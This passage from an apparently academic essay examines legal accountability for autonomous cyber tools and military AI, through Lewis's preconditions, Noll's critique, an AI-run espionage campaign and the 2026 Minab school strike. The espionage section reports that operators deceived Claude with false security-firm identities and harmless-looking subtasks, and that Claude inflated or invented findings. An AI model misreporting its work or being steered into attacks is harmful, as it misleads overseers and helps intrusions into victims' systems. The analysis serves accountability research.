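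Their proposal would cover the commander who ignored the engineers' warning. They read "should have known" as a negligence standard, so commanders could not excuse themselves by saying they did not understand the technology. If a weapon had mistaken a civilian network for a military one in training, its commander should have known it might do so again.

However, effective control tends to shrink as autonomy grows. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander's control is questionable when a weapon works inside a closed network, as Stuxnet did, and absent when a weapon pursues its own goal outside the framework of command. The commander of the least controllable weapon might therefore be the hardest to convict. They also say that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon where its behaviour is unpredictable, but this standard mainly helps to prove what the commander should have known,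 and Article 28 also requires control.

It also requires the subordinates to have committed crimes. Most crimes under the Rome Statute require intent and knowledge, so a court would have to decide either that software can have intent and knowledge or that it can commit a crime without them. Either decision would be a big step for a court that may try only natural persons.

Buchan and Tsagourias suggest a measure that would also help B discover the tool. They think that a commander who learns that a weapon is likely to commit crimes inside an enemy's closed network, and who cannot reach it, may need to tell the enemy it is there. B would then learn about the tool from A. Few commanders would give this warning willingly, because it would also help the enemy find out how the weapon got in.

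### Armed groups

If no individual had the required state of mind, Jain would rely on the responsibility of the warring parties. That is fairly straightforward if the party is a state. If it is an armed group, Lewis's chapter offers little help. He excludes such groups in a footnote, which refers readers to a 2020 book by Laura Íñigo Álvarez on their responsibility.

If rebels had run the tool, the five ICC preconditions would still apply to individual rebels, but the six for outsiders would not cover the group. Lewis's 2020 answer, that the law of armed conflict binds every party to a conflict, is a good reason to think the group has duties. But B's lawyers would also need rules to decide whose conduct counts as the group's and who must pay for the damage. The International Law Commission wrote its articles for states, and the articles cover rebels only in particular situations, such as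 when a state controls the rebels' operation or the rebels' movement becomes the new government.

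## The argument after 2021: military AI in general and operations involving AI agents

In 2021 Lewis suggested that his preconditions were general enough for other complex socio-technical systems, and in 2022 he extended his argument from cyber tools to every use of AI in armed conflict. His 2022 chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* keeps all nineteen preconditions, mostly in the same words, and replaces "autonomous cyber capabilities" with "AI-related tools and techniques". In the chapter, he also notes that "responsible AI" is not yet a legal term and proposes that anyone defining it for war should take the preconditions into account.

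The new scope covers much more than weapons. The US military used an AI program to schedule transport in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Lewis expects software to help decide whom to detain and when to release them, and to help aid workers predict where people will flee. But unlike the 2021 chapter, which also covered peacetime, the 2022 chapter covers only armed conflict, so the peacetime version of the hospital case would fall outside it.

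Detention is an example of what the preconditions might require away from the battlefield. One legal ground for detaining civilians in war is "imperative reasons of security". Software can't measure that directly, so its developers have to choose proxies, such as how often somebody phones a suspected fighter. A shopkeeper who phones much of the town might then score as highly as a courier for an armed group. Lewis's second precondition would require the detaining officials to understand the proxies well enough to notice the difference, which they can't do if they see only the score.

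### From applying the law to respecting it

Lewis now writes of "respecting" international law instead of "applying" it, which is his most visible change of wording. In the Geneva Conventions, states undertake to respect the conventions and to ensure respect for them, so telling a government that it failed to respect the law comes close to accusing it of a violation. The new wording makes Lewis's criticism sound more serious, but he has added no argument to support a more serious charge. He defines respect almost exactly as he had defined satisfactory application, and he still says only that a missing precondition "may be preclusive" of it.

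Lewis concedes that helping responsibility follow from a breach might be only a corollary of respecting the law, not part of it. In that case, a state could respect the law throughout an operation and still neglect the inquiry afterwards. That would weaken the preconditions about the aftermath, which depend heavily on his definition of respecting the law.

Lewis also softens the rule that only humans may apply the law, though not consistently. He now says that states may not hand the law's "primary" application to artificial agents, which suggests that they may hand over secondary tasks, but he doesn't say which tasks are secondary. His preceding sentence keeps the strict wording of 2021. The qualification appeared in the earlier chapter's conclusion, and he has now moved it into the body of the argument.

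Finally, in 2022 Lewis adds "administer" to his summary of what people must be able to do with a system. The 2021 version required them to be able to discern, attribute, understand and assess its use. He doesn't define "administer", but it presumably means running the system within its legal limits, which is a job more for the state's own operators than for investigators.

### The double black box

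Lewis describes a possible "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds technical opacity. The inner box is the software, whose results even its developers may be unable to explain. The outer box is the armed forces' reluctance to reveal how they combine sensors, data, algorithms and machines. Lewis writes that the parties to a conflict tend, at most, to declare in general terms that their people strictly obey the rules.

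This threatens the outsiders' preconditions most, because a state's own officials can usually get past the secrecy, while outsiders have to overcome both the secrecy and the difficulty of understanding the software. Even if the shopkeeper's lawyer obtains a copy of the detention software, the lawyer can't reproduce the score without the data that went into it on the day of the arrest. If the army releases the data too, the lawyer may still be unable to tell which proxy mattered, because the developers don't know either.

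Supporters of military AI say it can make war more lawful, and critics say the opposite. Lewis points out that the secrecy also keeps people outside the armed forces from reliably telling who is right.

### Noll's argument that the law cannot govern these weapons

Gregor Noll, a professor of international law at the University of Gothenburg, thinks the problem is more fundamental than secrecy. In a 2019 book chapter, he concluded that it is impossible to subject algorithmic warfare to the law. Lewis cites this conclusion in the last footnote of his 2021 chapter but does not answer it. The footnote is oddly placed, because it supports a sentence about whether states and others will commit to the preconditions in practice, and Noll's objection would apply even if every government were willing to do so.

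Noll (2021), in *AI, Law and Human Responsibility*, restates the argument by comparing law with machine learning. In law, a legislator writes down a rule, and people study it and try to live by what they have understood. In machine learning, developers choose an algorithm and training data, the program processes the data, and people decide whether to use the result. People still begin and end the process, but the program replaces human study in the middle, and often nobody can reconstruct how it reached its result.

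Noll then argues that law depends on being able to identify a responsible person. He traces AI to cybernetics, an approach to control dating from the 1940s in which it doesn't matter whether a human, a machine or a mixture of the two causes an event. He argues that in a largely autonomous weapon that uses machine learning, human and machine thinking merge so completely that nobody can know whether the users intended an attack on civilians. Criminal liability requires intent, and he considers the ban on attacking civilians "toothless" without that liability.

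Noll's most extreme example comes from an earlier article, *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014), which considers weapons that read signals from an operator's brain. People can detect and classify a target in about 200 milliseconds, before they are conscious of seeing it, so a weapon connected to those signals could fire before the operator consciously decides to. Noll concludes that operators or commanders could apply the law of war to such a weapon only through a review so thorough that it would remove the weapon's speed advantage. The ministry in the hospital case faces a similar choice between review and speed if a person has to approve every response.

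Noll also doubts that anyone can test these systems properly. Gordon (2021), in *On the Future Perfect of Artificial Intelligence and War*, a review of the 2019 book, explains that for Noll a realistic test would need a parallel history in which to observe a war fought with the weapon, so each deployment is a gamble. This is a problem for Lewis's requirement that officials understand a system's effects in the circumstances of its use, although any new weapon raises the same problem to some degree.

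Lewis and Noll both think that law works through human understanding and that somebody must be able to trace harm back to people. But Lewis treats these as conditions that a particular use of a system may or may not meet, whereas Noll thinks that a whole class of systems can't meet them.

Noll's conclusion is too strong. As Schmitt argues, a state can be responsible for violating another's sovereignty without intending to, so the law can still apply when nobody can establish what the operator intended. Noll himself proposes strict liability for opaque machine learning, modelled on German laws that made the operators of dangerous industries liable for accidents without proof of fault. If strict liability would work, the law can govern these systems, though not through rules that require a guilty mind. His argument is therefore much more convincing about the ICC, whose rules generally do require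 one.

He also reports that researchers predicted about 80 percent of outcomes in US asylum cases from the judge's name and the applicant's nationality alone. This complicates his picture of human law, because it suggests that human study of the evidence may matter less in practice than either he or Lewis assumes.

Sara Kendall, a legal scholar at the University of Kent, replied to Noll in the same book. In *Law's Ends*, Kendall (2019) argues that even if the law of armed conflict could govern these weapons, it would protect some populations better than others. European powers developed it to restrain violence among themselves while they were dividing up Africa. Unequal protection matters for Lewis's outsiders too, because the countries most exposed to such weapons may be the least able to investigate them. Kendall looks to political resistance rather than law, and discusses Project Maven,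 a US military programme for analysing intelligence with AI, which Google left after its employees protested.

### An espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation in which its model Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the hackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

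People kept the decisions that would matter most to a lawyer. They chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. That could satisfy the weaker version of Lewis's first precondition, with humans as the primary agents, provided somebody considered the law.

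The operators would have had more trouble meeting the second precondition, understanding the system. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. An operator who approves the next step because of a false report still makes a decision, but misunderstands the situation.

The operators had also deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and splitting the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Software can't judge whether an operation is lawful if its users lie about who they are and show it only parts of the operation, whether or not software should be allowed to make legal judgments in principle.

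Anthropic discovered the campaign because the hackers were using its service. It banned their accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Lewis's outsiders are mostly officials and judges, but here the first outsider to act was a private company. If the hackers had run an openly available model on their own computers, no provider could have noticed the campaign, and discovery would have depended on the victims or other investigators.

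Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. This technical work isn't legal judgment, so it doesn't breach even the strict version of the humans-only premise. But it suggests that outsiders may need AI to discover what another AI has done. The hackers' use of an agent may help outsiders in one respect, since Claude automatically documented each stage of the campaign. Anyone who obtained those files could reconstruct much of what happened.

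Attribution is less settled. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company has "high confidence" in its conclusion about China, but Anthropic's published report doesn't give the evidence. "State-sponsored" is not a legal test, so a victim state would still have to prove a closer link, such as Chinese instructions or control. In 2021 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that accusers should substantiate claims that a state organised wrongful cyber operations.

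Even with that proof, the victim might have no claim, because international law generally tolerates spying. Outsiders could discover the campaign, attribute it and fully understand it without finding a breach.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths. The incident tests only Lewis's wider argument about AI in war, because it was not a cyber operation.

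Public knowledge of AI's role comes mainly from leaks. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to this account, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The headline therefore puts too much of the blame on AI. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, the site had been recommended as a target by Maven, the targeting system that grew out of the project Google left.

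Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. His opinion is informed, but he did not claim to be reporting the review's findings.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, the model had played in the strike. In the espionage case, Anthropic could follow the operation closely enough to describe its stages, so how much a supplier knows about the use of its model evidently depends on what the customer lets it see.

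The US investigation began in March. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reports in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the results in July. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

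The UN mission reached its conclusion without them. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for Antiwar.com, the mission decided that the US had targeted the school building intentionally and had not hit it by accident while attacking a military facility next door. But the finding he quotes is of an "indiscriminate attack". The attackers may have hit the building they meant to hit without properly checking what it was, which would also fit Bloomberg's account of old intelligence.

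So outsiders discovered the strike, attributed it and assessed its legality without opening either black box. They could do this partly because missiles leave visible damage, unlike an operation that corrupts a server, and partly because "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. They can't yet establish who approved the target, what that person knew or how much weight that person gave to Maven's recommendation, all of which a prosecutor would need to know to convict anyone.

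If Bloomberg's account is right, secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than technical opacity. The Pentagon's investigators seem to have worked out what went wrong, but the government has not published their findings, and a more explainable algorithm would not change that.

The case also shows that a human decision may guarantee little. If Petraeus is right that a person made the decision in Minab, the failure would lie in Lewis's second and fourth preconditions, because the people involved did not understand how old the system's information was or did not assess the target properly before the strike. Both failures would belong to the wider socio-technical system, including its imagery and staffing, as much as to the software.

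Apart from any question about AI, a trial at the ICC is unlikely because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute. The court would normally need Iran to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council to refer the case.

The missing findings matter beyond this one strike. Newsweek reported that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If outdated imagery misled the people who chose the school, it may have misled them about other targets too. Outsiders can't check whether it did without the Pentagon's records.
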